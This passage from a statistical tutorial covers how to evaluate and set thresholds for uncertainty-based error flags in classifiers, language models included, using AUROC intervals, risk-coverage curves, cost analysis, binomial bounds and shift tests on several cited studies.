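$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random wrong predictions both score above a random right one, and $Q_2$ the probability that a random wrong prediction scores above two random right ones. They account for the dependence between pairs that share a prediction.

| Wrong | Right | AUROC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
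| 2,000 | 18,000 | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.75 | 0.065 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

The third row has ten times as many right predictions as the second, but its interval is almost as wide. When errors are rare, the number of errors determines how precise the AUROC estimate is, so a report of AUROC should always include that number.

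The formula assumes scores with few ties, and it works poorly when the AUROC is near 1. For the predictions of Rajamohan and colleagues, it gives an interval of 0.80 to 1.02, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. Computing the interval for $\ln(A/(1-A))$ and converting the limits back gives a more sensible 0.73 to 0.97.

Noether's power formula, which Choi uses for Mann-Whitney tests, estimates how many items a test needs. If the classifier gets 10% of items wrong, about 180 items give an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.70 at the 5% significance level. Detecting an AUROC of 0.60 takes about 730 items, and detecting one of 0.55 takes about 2,900. These sample sizes are for showing that the AUROC differs from 0.5, and estimating it with a narrow confidence interval takes more items.

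The bootstrap, another way to get an interval, draws a sample the size of the test set from its items, with replacement, and computes the AUROC. The user repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, warns that this simple version can be far too optimistic with few cases. In simulations with 20 cases and a true recall or precision of 0.95, only 66% of its "95%" intervals contained the true value. Those simulations did not cover AUROC, but a high AUROC based on a handful of errors deserves the same caution.

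Both methods estimate how the AUROC would vary if the user drew new items and ran the classifier on each. Random variation in the sampled outputs already contributes to the differences between items' scores, so the interval includes it as long as every item has its own independent runs. The interval does not include variation from anything all the items share, such as an ensemble, a single prompt wording, or one set of dropout masks used for the whole test. For example, if the same five networks score every item, retraining them would change all the scores together. The user can measure this variation only by repeating the test with another ensemble, wording or set of masks.

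Sometimes the user only wants to classify a fixed set of items, such as an archive of 500 documents. The AUROC then varies only because the outputs are sampled, so an interval meant for new items is too wide. To measure this variation, the user can draw several new sets of outputs for the same documents and compute the AUROC for each.

### How a test can mislead

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Several scans of one patient or several texts by one author usually are not, because a classifier that misreads one of them is likely to misread the others. For a simple proportion such as the error rate, clustering multiplies the variance by a "design effect" of about

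$$1 + \rho(B-1),$$

where $B$ is the average number of items per source and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sources. With 30 texts from each of 20 people and a correlation of 0.11, the design effect is 4.2, so the 600 texts are worth about 143 independent ones. In Anglin's simulations of data like these, with 5 to 50 people, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

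For AUROC, the user can bootstrap whole sources instead of single items, so that each draw picks a person at random and keeps all of that person's texts. In the simulations with about 30 texts per person, the resulting intervals were still too narrow, with 92% coverage for 20 people even after a small-sample adjustment. Also resampling the texts within each chosen person raised coverage to 95%, but it made the intervals too wide when each person had only three texts. Collecting more sources helps more than collecting more items from each. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.1, Anglin finds that 400 texts give a margin of error of 0.043 in groups of 10 and 0.093 in groups of 50.

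Treating each sampled output as a separate row causes the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose a user has ten outputs for each of 200 items and enters all 2,000 as separate rows, each with its item's score and whether the item's prediction was right. The AUROC remains 0.75, but the software counts 200 errors instead of 20, and the interval shrinks from 0.62–0.88 to 0.71–0.79 without any new information. Running several models on the same prompts is a milder case, because a prompt that is difficult for one model is often difficult for the others. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, four models on 130 prompts provide about as much information about the error rate as 274 independent results, not 520.

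Trying many measures also produces good results by chance. If ten independent scores have no connection to errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. With 20 wrong and 180 right predictions, the best of the ten will have an average AUROC of about 0.60. The effect is smaller for real measures computed from the same outputs, because they are closely related. It also arises when the user tries several temperatures, prompts and numbers of outputs.

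Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive among $m$ tests. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It does not correct the AUROC of the best-scoring measure, which will still be too high on average. Testing that measure on new items gives an unbiased estimate.

Pooling tasks of different difficulty can make a score look useful when it only identifies the task. Suppose there are two tasks of 1,000 items each. On the easy one, the classifier is wrong on 5% of items and every item has a variation ratio of 0.1. On the hard one, it is wrong on 40% and every item has a ratio of 0.3. Within each task all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the items are pooled, the AUROC is 0.75, because most of the errors come from the hard task and most of the right predictions come from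 the easy one.

The pooled AUROC is relevant if reviewers will receive both tasks in the same proportions as in the pooled data, although the name of the task would then work equally well as a score. Computing the AUROC separately for each task shows whether the score adds anything beyond the task name. A permutation test can make the same adjustment by shuffling the right and wrong marks only within each task.

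### Comparing two measures on the same items

When two scores are tested on the same items, an unusual set of items tends to raise or lower both AUROCs together. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores this correlation. Suppose two scores have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 on the same 20 wrong and 180 right predictions. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.14 to 0.22 if the two estimates were independent, but from −0.02 to 0.10 if their correlation were 0.9. The narrower interval still includes zero, but it rules out a large disadvantage for the second score.

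DeLong's test computes this interval from the items. For each wrong item $i$, let $V_i$ be the share of right items that score below it, and for each right item $j$, let $W_j$ be the share of wrong items that score above it, counting ties as one half. Both sets of shares average to the AUROC. The user computes them for both measures and takes the differences, $\Delta V_i$ and $\Delta W_j$. The standard error of the difference in AUROC is then

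$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta V)}{n_1} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta W)}{n_0}}.$$

Items that both measures rank alike have differences near zero and add little to the standard error.

A paired bootstrap can also compare the two AUROCs, by resampling. Each draw selects items along with both of their scores and their right or wrong mark, and the user records the difference between the AUROCs. For clustered data, the user can draw whole patients or prompts instead. With either method, both measures must refer to the same predictions. Otherwise the comparison also reflects how many errors each system makes and how obvious those errors are.

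### The answer-instability study

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested counted entropy on four language models. They gave each model 130 prompts: 50 school arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions, and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. They sampled five outputs per prompt at temperature 0.7, took the most common answer as the prediction, and used the entropy of the answers as the score. The error counts below follow from the accuracies they report, and the intervals come from a bootstrap.

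| Model | Errors | Errors on constraint tasks | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 0.643 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 10 | 0.793 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 10 | 0.799 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.66 to 0.84 |

The five answers were unanimous for 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and 40 of these predictions were wrong (9.5%). Of the 99 predictions with any disagreement, 61 were wrong (62%). The total of 101 errors agrees with another count in the paper. The pooled association between disagreement and error is strong, even allowing for the 520 results coming from only 130 prompts.

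Much of it comes from the constraint tasks, where the AUROC was 0.963. For these tasks, a program checked whether each output obeyed the instruction, and Arana and colleagues used its verdict, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", as the model's answer. The same five verdicts then determined both the entropy and whether the prediction was right:

| Outputs that obey the instruction | Entropy (nats) | Prediction |
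|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 0.50 | right |
| 3 | 0.67 | right |
| 2 | 0.67 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.50 | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | wrong |

An AUROC of 0.963 means that most of the right predictions had five successes, while nearly all the wrong ones had one or two. The models seldom failed a constraint all five times. This result reflects how often these models fail and is no use as a warning, because computing the entropy requires the checking program. Anyone who has that program already knows which outputs break the rule and can return one that obeys it.

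On the other tasks the AUROC was much lower, at 0.656 for multiple choice and 0.680 for arithmetic, because more than half of the models' errors were the same in all five outputs and entropy could not reveal them. The published figures imply this. An error with unanimous verdicts can at best tie with a right prediction on entropy, so the AUROC of 0.963 on constraint tasks allows at most two such errors among the 30 there. At least 38 of the 40 unanimous errors must therefore come from the other tasks, which had 71 errors in total.

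The score is still somewhat informative on those questions. The same counts imply that at least 45% of the predictions with disagreement were wrong there, compared with 10% to 12% of the unanimous ones.

The mixture of tasks may also explain GPT-4o's low AUROC. Arana and colleagues attribute it to the model's high accuracy, which left few errors to detect, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only five more errors and had the highest AUROC of the four models. GPT-4o made no errors on constraint tasks, so its AUROC of 0.643 reflects only the other tasks and is close to the AUROCs for those tasks. Ten of Sonnet's 19 errors were on constraint tasks. If those ten had an AUROC of about 0.95 against Sonnet's right predictions, the other nine would have had one of about 0.63.

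GPT-4o's interval is wide because the model made only 14 errors, so the data are consistent with anything from a nearly useless score to a fairly good one. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives an even wider interval, 0.48 to 0.81, probably because it doesn't account for ties, which are common here because most predictions had an entropy of exactly 0.

Arana and colleagues conclude that their score matches semantic entropy, but they computed semantic entropy by exact matching of the same extracted answers, which they acknowledge makes the two functionally equivalent. The AUROCs should therefore be identical, but for GPT-4o they report 0.643 for one and 0.609 for the other, with the same interval for both to three decimal places. At least one of these figures is probably a mistake, and the comparison provides no evidence about semantic entropy on free text.

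They also report that asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3% when applied only to prompts with disagreement, and to 100% when applied to all prompts. Accuracy would reach 92.3% if the instruction corrected all 61 errors on the prompts with disagreement and introduced no new ones. GPT-4o-mini had answered 40% of the multiple-choice questions wrongly, so a perfect score after one new instruction is hard to believe. The paper attributes it partly to including easy tasks, but 100% overall accuracy requires a perfect score on the hard tasks too.

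### The bearing-fault study

Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, classified vibration recordings of machine bearings as normal or as showing one of three faults. They averaged the probability vectors of three different models and used the entropy of the mean as one of their scores. On one dataset the main test produced no errors, so no score could be tested there. On the other, they trained the models on bearings turning at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested them at 1,000. Accuracy fell to 40.6%, below the 50.0% a classifier would get by always answering "normal".

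Their median-split test compares error rates above and below the median entropy. In the upper half, 74.6% of predictions were wrong, compared with 44.2% in the lower half ($p \approx 10^{-123}$). Flagging every prediction in the upper half would catch 63% of the errors but also flag 31% of the right predictions, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66. That is a moderate effect, and the p-value is so small mainly because the test includes 5,859 predictions.

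Those predictions are far from independent. Each one covers a short window of a recording, neighbouring windows share half of their data, and all the windows come from four files, one for each class. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within files would reduce the effective sample size for the error rate to about 79 windows. One file per class is too few to estimate this correlation. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present their results as describing only this test set.

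The classes also differ greatly in difficulty. The error rate was 15% for faults in the outer ring and 79% for normal bearings, which made up half of the windows. If the models gave normal windows higher entropy, the median split would show a large gap in error rates even if entropy were unrelated to errors within each class. Comparing the error rates of high-entropy and low-entropy windows within each class would test this.

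The paper's stratified test controls for the probability of the second most likely class. It divides the windows into five bands by that probability and measures the correlation between entropy and error in each band. The correlation was positive in all five bands and significant in four. The main analysis does not correct for multiple tests, but according to the paper, the same four correlations would remain significant if it did. Dependence between windows is a more serious problem, because the p-values assume thousands of independent observations and correcting for five tests does not change that assumption.

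The median split does not show how the error rate varies within each half. When the windows were divided into tenths by entropy, the error rate was 15.5% in the lowest tenth, rose to 84.5% in the fifth, and stayed between 71% and 78% in the top five. Low entropy therefore identified a fairly safe group. Among the more uncertain windows, a higher score did not mean a higher risk, so a reviewer with time for only a few of them would gain nothing by starting with the highest scores.

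The paper also compares scores by the error rate among the unflagged windows, averaged over every possible number of flags. The lowest average, 0.377, came from the confidence of logistic regression, one of the three models, used on its own. The entropy of the combined models gave 0.392. But these averages refer to different predictions. Logistic regression alone was wrong on 42.1% of the windows and the combination on 59.4%, so flagging at random would give averages of 0.421 and 0.594. Compared with random flagging, confidence lowered the average by 0.04 and entropy lowered it by 0.20. Logistic regression came first because it made fewer errors, even though its confidence was much worse at finding them than entropy was at finding the combination's errors.

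## Setting a threshold and deciding whether to deploy

A prediction is flagged for review when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer errors among the unflagged predictions but gives the reviewer more to check. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of items left unflagged, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. The ten items from the Mann-Whitney example, four of them wrong, give three points on the curve:

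| Rule | Coverage | Errors among unflagged items | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Flag variation ratios above 0.2 | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Flag variation ratios above 0 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. To compute it, the user sorts the items from most to least certain, takes the error rate among the first $k$ for every $k$, and averages these rates. Lower values are better. If the uncertainty score is unrelated to errors, the AURC equals the classifier's overall error rate on average.

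AURC became popular partly because AUROC does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this is a problem when a scoring method also changes the classifier, as dropout can. A method that lowers accuracy may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

Suppose system A gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong, and its score has an AUROC of 0.80. System B gives the same predictions and scores on 900 of the items, including all 50 errors, but gets the other 100 wrong and gives them its highest scores. B's AUROC is about 0.93, because two thirds of its errors rank above every correct prediction. But after a user reviews the 100 items B scored highest, 5.6% of the rest are still wrong, while A's error rate is 5% without any review.

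Jaeger and colleagues proposed AURC as the main measure because it depends on both accuracy and ranking. Their benchmark included predictive entropy from 50 dropout runs, but the best method overall was the largest probability in the network's ordinary output.

Two years later, three of the four authors helped to write a criticism of AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it gives too much weight to errors with very low uncertainty scores. The reason is clear from a formula in *UtilityBench* (2026), where $e_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th most certain prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise:

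$$\mathrm{AURC} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With 1,000 items, an error on the most certain item adds 0.0075 to AURC, about ten times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking, which adds 0.0007. Traub and colleagues found a case, on a standard set of small photographs, in which dropout entropy had a better AURC than the score of a rival system that was more accurate and ranked its errors better. A few of the rival's 446 errors, made with high confidence on ambiguous or mislabelled images, were enough to reverse the comparison.

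Their alternative replaces selective risk with the share of *all* items that are both wrong and unflagged. In the ranking of 1,000 items, the most certain error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, follows directly from AUROC and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. It is 0.011 for system A and 0.020 for system B, so it correctly prefers A. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. AUGRC is the safer choice for comparing systems, especially when some test labels may be wrong.

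Neither area isolates the quality of the score, because both also depend on accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) therefore rescales AURC so that 0 means perfect ranking and 1 means random ranking:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

In the bearing-fault study, the rescaled measure is about 0.45 for the entropy of the combined models and 0.86 for the confidence of logistic regression, although their AURCs were almost equal. It still gives confident errors the same excessive weight.

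Published AURCs may also differ because researchers compute them differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the range of coverages it includes, which raises the value slightly. It also warns that pooling the predictions from several rounds of training can give a different AURC from averaging the rounds.

### When the flag pays

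All these areas under curves average over many thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A user needs a single threshold, and the best choice depends on how much effort review takes and how much harm missed errors cause.

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 items wrong, and a threshold flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. It flags 300 + 950 = 1,250 predictions, of which 24% are errors. The other 8,750 predictions contain 200 errors, so the selective risk is 2.3% at a coverage of 87.5%. Reviewing 1,250 random items would catch only about 63 errors and leave the error rate among the rest at 5%.

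Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing one item and $m$ the cost of a missed error, and assume that reviewers correct every error they see. Without any review, the errors cost $500m$. With the flag, the total is $1{,}250r + 200m$. The flag therefore pays if $300m > 1{,}250r$, which means that a missed error has to cost more than 4.2 times as much as a review. In general, the condition is

$$\text{share of flags that are errors} > \frac{r}{m}.$$

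Reviewing every item costs $10{,}000r$ and leaves no errors. This is cheaper than using the flag if a missed error costs more than about 44 times as much as a review. The table shows the total costs when a review costs $2.

| Cost of a missed error | No review | Review flagged items | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $20,000 |
| $20 | $10,000 | $6,500 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $50,000 | $22,500 | $20,000 |

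Reviewers also make mistakes. If they fix only 80% of the flagged errors and wrongly change 2% of the flagged correct predictions, the review removes 240 errors and adds 19. A missed error then has to cost at least 5.7 times as much as a review for the savings to cover the reviews. Sampling adds another $900 if each of the 10,000 items needs nine extra outputs at one cent each.

Flagging can produce a net saving even when the threshold is too low. Suppose 500 of the 1,250 flags have high scores and include 220 errors, while the other 750 have moderate scores and include 80. If a review costs $r$ and a missed error costs $5r$, at least 20% of the flags must be errors for reviewing them to break even. Errors make up 24% of all the flags, but only 11% of those with moderate scores. Raising the threshold to exclude the moderate scores increases the net saving from $250r$ to $600r$. Lowering the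 threshold is therefore worthwhile only as long as the *additional* flags contain enough errors to justify reviewing them.

For a calibrated classifier, the true variation ratio is the chance of error, so the best threshold on it would be $r/m$. In practice, the user has to measure the share of errors at each score on labelled items. That share also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of predictions were wrong and the method still flagged 60% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, only 5.7% of the flagged predictions would be errors. Reviewing them would break even only if a missed error cost 17.5 times as much as a review.

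These calculations weight every error equally. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, even if one makes its most harmful errors with the most confidence. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk with a general loss, so the user can weight unflagged errors by severity instead of just counting them. In the police reports, for example, a missed case of mental illness could count ten times as much as a false alarm.

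### A threshold belongs to one set-up

The simplest rule is to flag any disagreement among the sampled outputs. If an item has label shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the rule flags it with probability $1 - 0.9^N - 0.1^N$, which rises steeply with the number of outputs, $N$. The last column shows how many of 10,000 items the rule would flag if the classifier got 5% of them wrong and the less likely label had a share of 0.05 on right predictions and 0.3 on wrong ones.

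| Outputs per item | Chance of flagging a 0.9/0.1 item | Flags among 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 2,560 |
| 10 | 65% | 4,300 |
| 20 | 88% | 6,590 |

A user who increases $N$ from 5 to 20 to get more precise scores, but keeps the same flagging rule, sends more than twice as many items to reviewers. The classifier labeled most of the additional items correctly.

A correction formula can have the same effect. Suppose a user with five outputs and two classes flags entropies above 0.55 nats. This rule flags a 3-2 split, which has an entropy of 0.67, but not a 4-1 split, which has an entropy of 0.50. The Miller-Madow correction adds 0.1 to both, so the rule now flags 4-1 splits as well. In the same example, the share of correct predictions that are flagged rises from 2% to 23%.

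Temperature changes the scores, so the same item can be above a threshold at one temperature and below it at another. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, found a large effect with models that answer questions about images. They always judged the answer generated at temperature 0.1, but computed the highest token entropy from either that answer or a second one generated at temperature 1. For short answers, the AUROC was 0.62 using entropy at temperature 0.1 and 0.75 using entropy at temperature 1. Nearly all the entropies at temperature 0.1 were close to zero, so a threshold chosen at that temperature would be far too low for scores computed at temperature 1.

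A new prompt or model version also requires a new threshold, and providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Even a change meant to improve the probabilities can make the flag worse at identifying errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular calibration methods made right and wrong predictions harder to separate, as measured by both AURC and AUROC. They explain that these methods often match average confidence to accuracy without keeping the two groups apart.

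After any such change, the user should rerun the labelled items under the new settings and choose the threshold again. Flagging the same share of items as before is a poor substitute, because the new scores may rank different items highest.

### How often the flag changes

Sampling a second set of outputs with identical settings can change which items are flagged. With five outputs for each of the same 10,000 items, flagging variation ratios above 0.3 selects the items whose outputs split 3-2. The first set of outputs flags about 435 items, roughly half of them errors. A second set also flags about 435, but only about 102 items are flagged both times.

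The flag changes on only 6.7% of all items but on 49% of the wrong predictions, so an overall average hides this problem. A report on stability should therefore include the share of flags that recur and the share of errors flagged in both sets.

With twenty sampled outputs, and a flag whenever three or more differ from the modal label, both sets flag 93% of the errors, compared with 19% for the five-output rule. The flags on correct predictions still vary between sets because these predictions all have the same true variation ratio in this example, so chance alone determines which ones get a flag.

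Staff should not rerun a flagged item and release the prediction if the second set of outputs raises no flag. Under the five-output rule, this practice would reduce the share of errors caught from 44% to 19%.

Published tests usually report how much averages vary, and readers can infer little from this about individual flags. For example, Seifi and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds and found that each method's average AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

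In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the same network in two computing environments, and small differences in rounding changed 0.18% of its decisions about whether a finding was present. Those runs involved no deliberate randomness, so the figure suggests a minimum for how often decisions change but doesn't show how flags based on sampled outputs would behave.

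### Bounding the errors that remain

A user who leaves most predictions unchecked needs an upper limit on the error rate among them. The exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson provides one:

1. Choose the threshold on one labelled set.
2. Apply it to a second labelled set, with new outputs for every item.
3. Count the unflagged items, $u$, and the errors among them, $k$.
4. Find the error rate $q$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time.

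The last step means solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{u}{j}q^{\,j}(1-q)^{u-j} = 0.05.$$

If there are no errors, the solution is $1 - 0.05^{1/u}$, the same formula as for identical outputs. For 300 unflagged items it is 1.0%.

| Errors among 300 unflagged items | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 2.3% | 4.3% |

The last row has the same error rate as the unflagged items in the cost example, but its bound is almost twice that rate. With 69 errors among 3,000 unflagged items, the observed rate would still be 2.3%, but the bound would fall to 2.8%. The bound depends only on the unflagged items, so the user doesn't need to label the flagged ones in the second set.

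The second set is necessary because a threshold chosen for its low error rate on one set of items will usually have a higher error rate on new ones. The alternative is to fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance and correct the bound for all of them. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used this correction with a network that classifies small photographs with 92.9% accuracy. The paper tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled items, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 5% of the unflagged predictions were wrong. The correction raises the number of error-free unflagged items needed to show that a combination's error rate is below 5% from 59, if only one combination is tested, to 171 for each of the 315.

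For the entropy of the network's ordinary output, the number of labelled items determined how many predictions could go unchecked:

| Labelled items | Coverage on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

With 1,000 labelled items, the chosen threshold left 846 unflagged, of which 15 were wrong. The corrected upper bound on the error rate among unflagged items was 4.0%, compared with 2.7% if a single rule had been fixed in advance. On the test images, 2.05% of unflagged predictions were wrong, well within the limit.

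Gogulapati's flag would also be worth using at fairly low error costs. Flagging the 10% of test images with the highest entropy caught 427 of the 708 errors, and 43% of the flagged images were errors. At that rate, reviewing the flagged images would break even if a missed error cost 2.3 times as much as a review. These results come from one trained network and one image collection, without repeated sampling or any change in the data.

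*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average gap between the error rate a threshold is meant to achieve and the rate on test data. Under this measure, error rates of 2% and 8% count as equally bad when the target is 5%. This is suitable for predicting the workload accurately, but a cautious bound on the error rate is better for limiting harm.

#### What the bound assumes

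The binomial bound requires several conditions:

- The test items are independent. Several texts by one author are not, and they make the bound too low.
- They come from the same population as the items in use, in the same proportions.
- The classifier, the prompt, the number of outputs and the threshold stay the same.
- The reference labels are right. Otherwise the bound limits disagreement with the labels, which may be higher or lower than the error rate.

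Even under these conditions, the bound applies only to the overall rate. The classifier could have a 1% error rate among all unflagged items and still get 20% wrong in a group that makes up 5% of them. A separate bound for each important group would reveal this, but it takes more labels. To show with 95% overall confidence that the error rate is below 1% in each of four groups, the user needs about 440 unflagged items from each group, with no errors among them.

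### When the data change

When the data shift, the second condition no longer holds, and this may not be visible in the number of flags. The table compares two ways the error rate in the cost example could rise from 5% to 15%. In both, 10% of correct predictions are still flagged.

| Situation | Flags | Error rate among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,250 | 2.3% |
| More errors, flag still catches 60% | 1,750 | 7.3% |
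| More errors, flag catches only 20% | 1,150 | 13.6% |

In the second row, reviewers would notice the extra work. The third row is worse for the user, but the number of flags falls slightly, which can happen if the classifier repeats the same wrong answer on the new kind of item.

#### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, using thresholds chosen on the NIH images.

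The networks still ranked X-rays well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds often failed. The first network detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford, even though its AUROC for edema at Stanford was 0.83. The second network detected none there. Detection improved for some other findings, such as atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), where the second network's rate rose from 49.5% at the NIH to 70.0% at Stanford. A user could not have predicted from the NIH results whether a given threshold would become too strict or too loose.

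These thresholds separate positive findings from negative ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about thresholds for doubtful predictions. The study also tested error detection more directly, using the distance from the threshold as a measure of confidence. For positive findings, this measure separated right from wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 across the hospitals. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's positive findings were wrong, compared with 42% of the more confident half. The measure was still useful at the new hospital, but far too weak to justify leaving the confident findings unchecked.

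Chapagai and colleagues measured whether the image regions that influenced a decision lay within the chest, and combined this signal with confidence using weights fitted at the NIH. For the first network, the relationship between this signal and correct decisions was reversed in Hanoi, so the combined score detected errors less well than confidence alone. They recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample before use.

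#### One threshold for several tasks

The same entropy threshold can be more useful at one site than at another. An early study, *Sensor-Type Classification in Buildings* (Hong, Ortiz and colleagues, 2015), classified sensors by their readings using random forests, which combine many decision trees. It flagged sensors with high entropy and suggested a threshold between 0.4 and 0.45. In one building, this caught about 30% of the errors, and about 30% of the flagged sensors were misclassified. In the other, both figures were about 50%, but they are very uncertain because that building had only 13 errors.

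When Hong and colleagues trained the forest in one building and used it in the other, the same threshold caught about 75% of the errors in both directions. The forest made many more mistakes in the new building, but they tended to have high entropy. A flag can therefore become more or less effective at a new site, and finding out which requires labelled items from that site.

Seifi and colleagues tested a shared threshold on twelve models and six sets of questions about images. For each model and score, they pooled up to 60 questions from each set, chose the threshold that gave the most correct decisions, and applied it to all six sets. A decision was correct if it flagged a wrong answer or left a right one unflagged, so flagging nothing would be correct as often as the model was. The table compares this baseline with semantic entropy from ten outputs, averaged over the models.

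| Answer length | Correct decisions if nothing is flagged (%) | Correct decisions with the shared threshold (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0 | 67.8 | 0.73 |
| One sentence | 68.7 | 65.0 | 0.64 |
| Long | 55.6 | 66.7 | 0.72 |

For one-sentence answers, the shared threshold gave worse decisions than never flagging anything, although the score still ranked errors better than chance. With five outputs, the accuracy of those decisions fell further, to 60.6%. A threshold chosen on a mixture of tasks can therefore be wrong for one of them. The flag could still be useful for one-sentence answers if missed errors matter more than false alarms, because accuracy counts the two equally.

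The test was also fairly easy, because every question set contributed to the data used to choose the threshold. A new task could give worse results.

Seifi and colleagues also asked how many answers could go unchecked if up to 20% of those answers could be wrong. A perfect score would leave all the right answers unflagged, plus enough wrong ones to reach the limit. For a model with accuracy $a$, its coverage (the share of answers left unflagged) would be $a/0.8$, which is 78% for short answers. Semantic entropy from ten outputs reached 47%, and the best single method reached 51%. Both results are optimistic because they use the threshold that works best on the test questions themselves. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is ready for safe deployment.

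### Using, restricting or rejecting the flag

Before relying on a flag, the user should set a limit for the error rate among unflagged items and then check the following on labelled items from the place where the classifier will work:

1. **Ranking.** Wrong predictions tend to have higher scores than right ones, and the interval for the AUROC excludes values too low to be useful.
2. **Cost.** The flag catches clearly more errors than a random review of the same size, and enough of the flags just above the threshold are errors to pay for their review.
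3. **Remaining errors.** The upper bound on the error rate among unflagged items is below the limit, both overall and in each group where errors would be especially harmful.
4. **Stability.** A second set of outputs flags most of the same errors.
5. **Capacity.** Reviewers can handle the expected number of flags, and a trial shows that they correct most of the errors they receive.

If the flag passes every check, the user can accept unflagged predictions without review. If it passes only for certain labels, sites or types of item, the user should restrict it to those and have a person review everything else. If the flag fails the stability check, $N$ may just be too small, so the check is worth repeating with more outputs before the user gives up on the flag.

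The user should not exempt unflagged items from review if the errors among them exceed the limit at every threshold the review budget allows. This will happen if the classifier often repeats the same wrong label across samples. The score may still help to decide which items reviewers see first, provided that they eventually see them all.

Checks made before deployment cannot detect later changes, so the user also needs to regularly audit a random sample of unflagged items. The sample has to be random because choosing the unflagged items with the highest scores would miss errors where all the sampled outputs agree. Reviewers should label the audited items without seeing the classifier's answer, and ideally without knowing which items were flagged.

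In the cost example, an audit of 300 unflagged items would find about seven errors on average. Suppose the user stops relying on the flag whenever an audit finds at least 13. If the error rate among unflagged items has not changed, about 2% of audits would find that many. If the rate had risen to 7.3%, about 98% of audits would find at least 13 errors. Each audit adds 300 reviews to the 1,250 that the flag requires, and these should be counted when calculating whether the flag is worthwhile.

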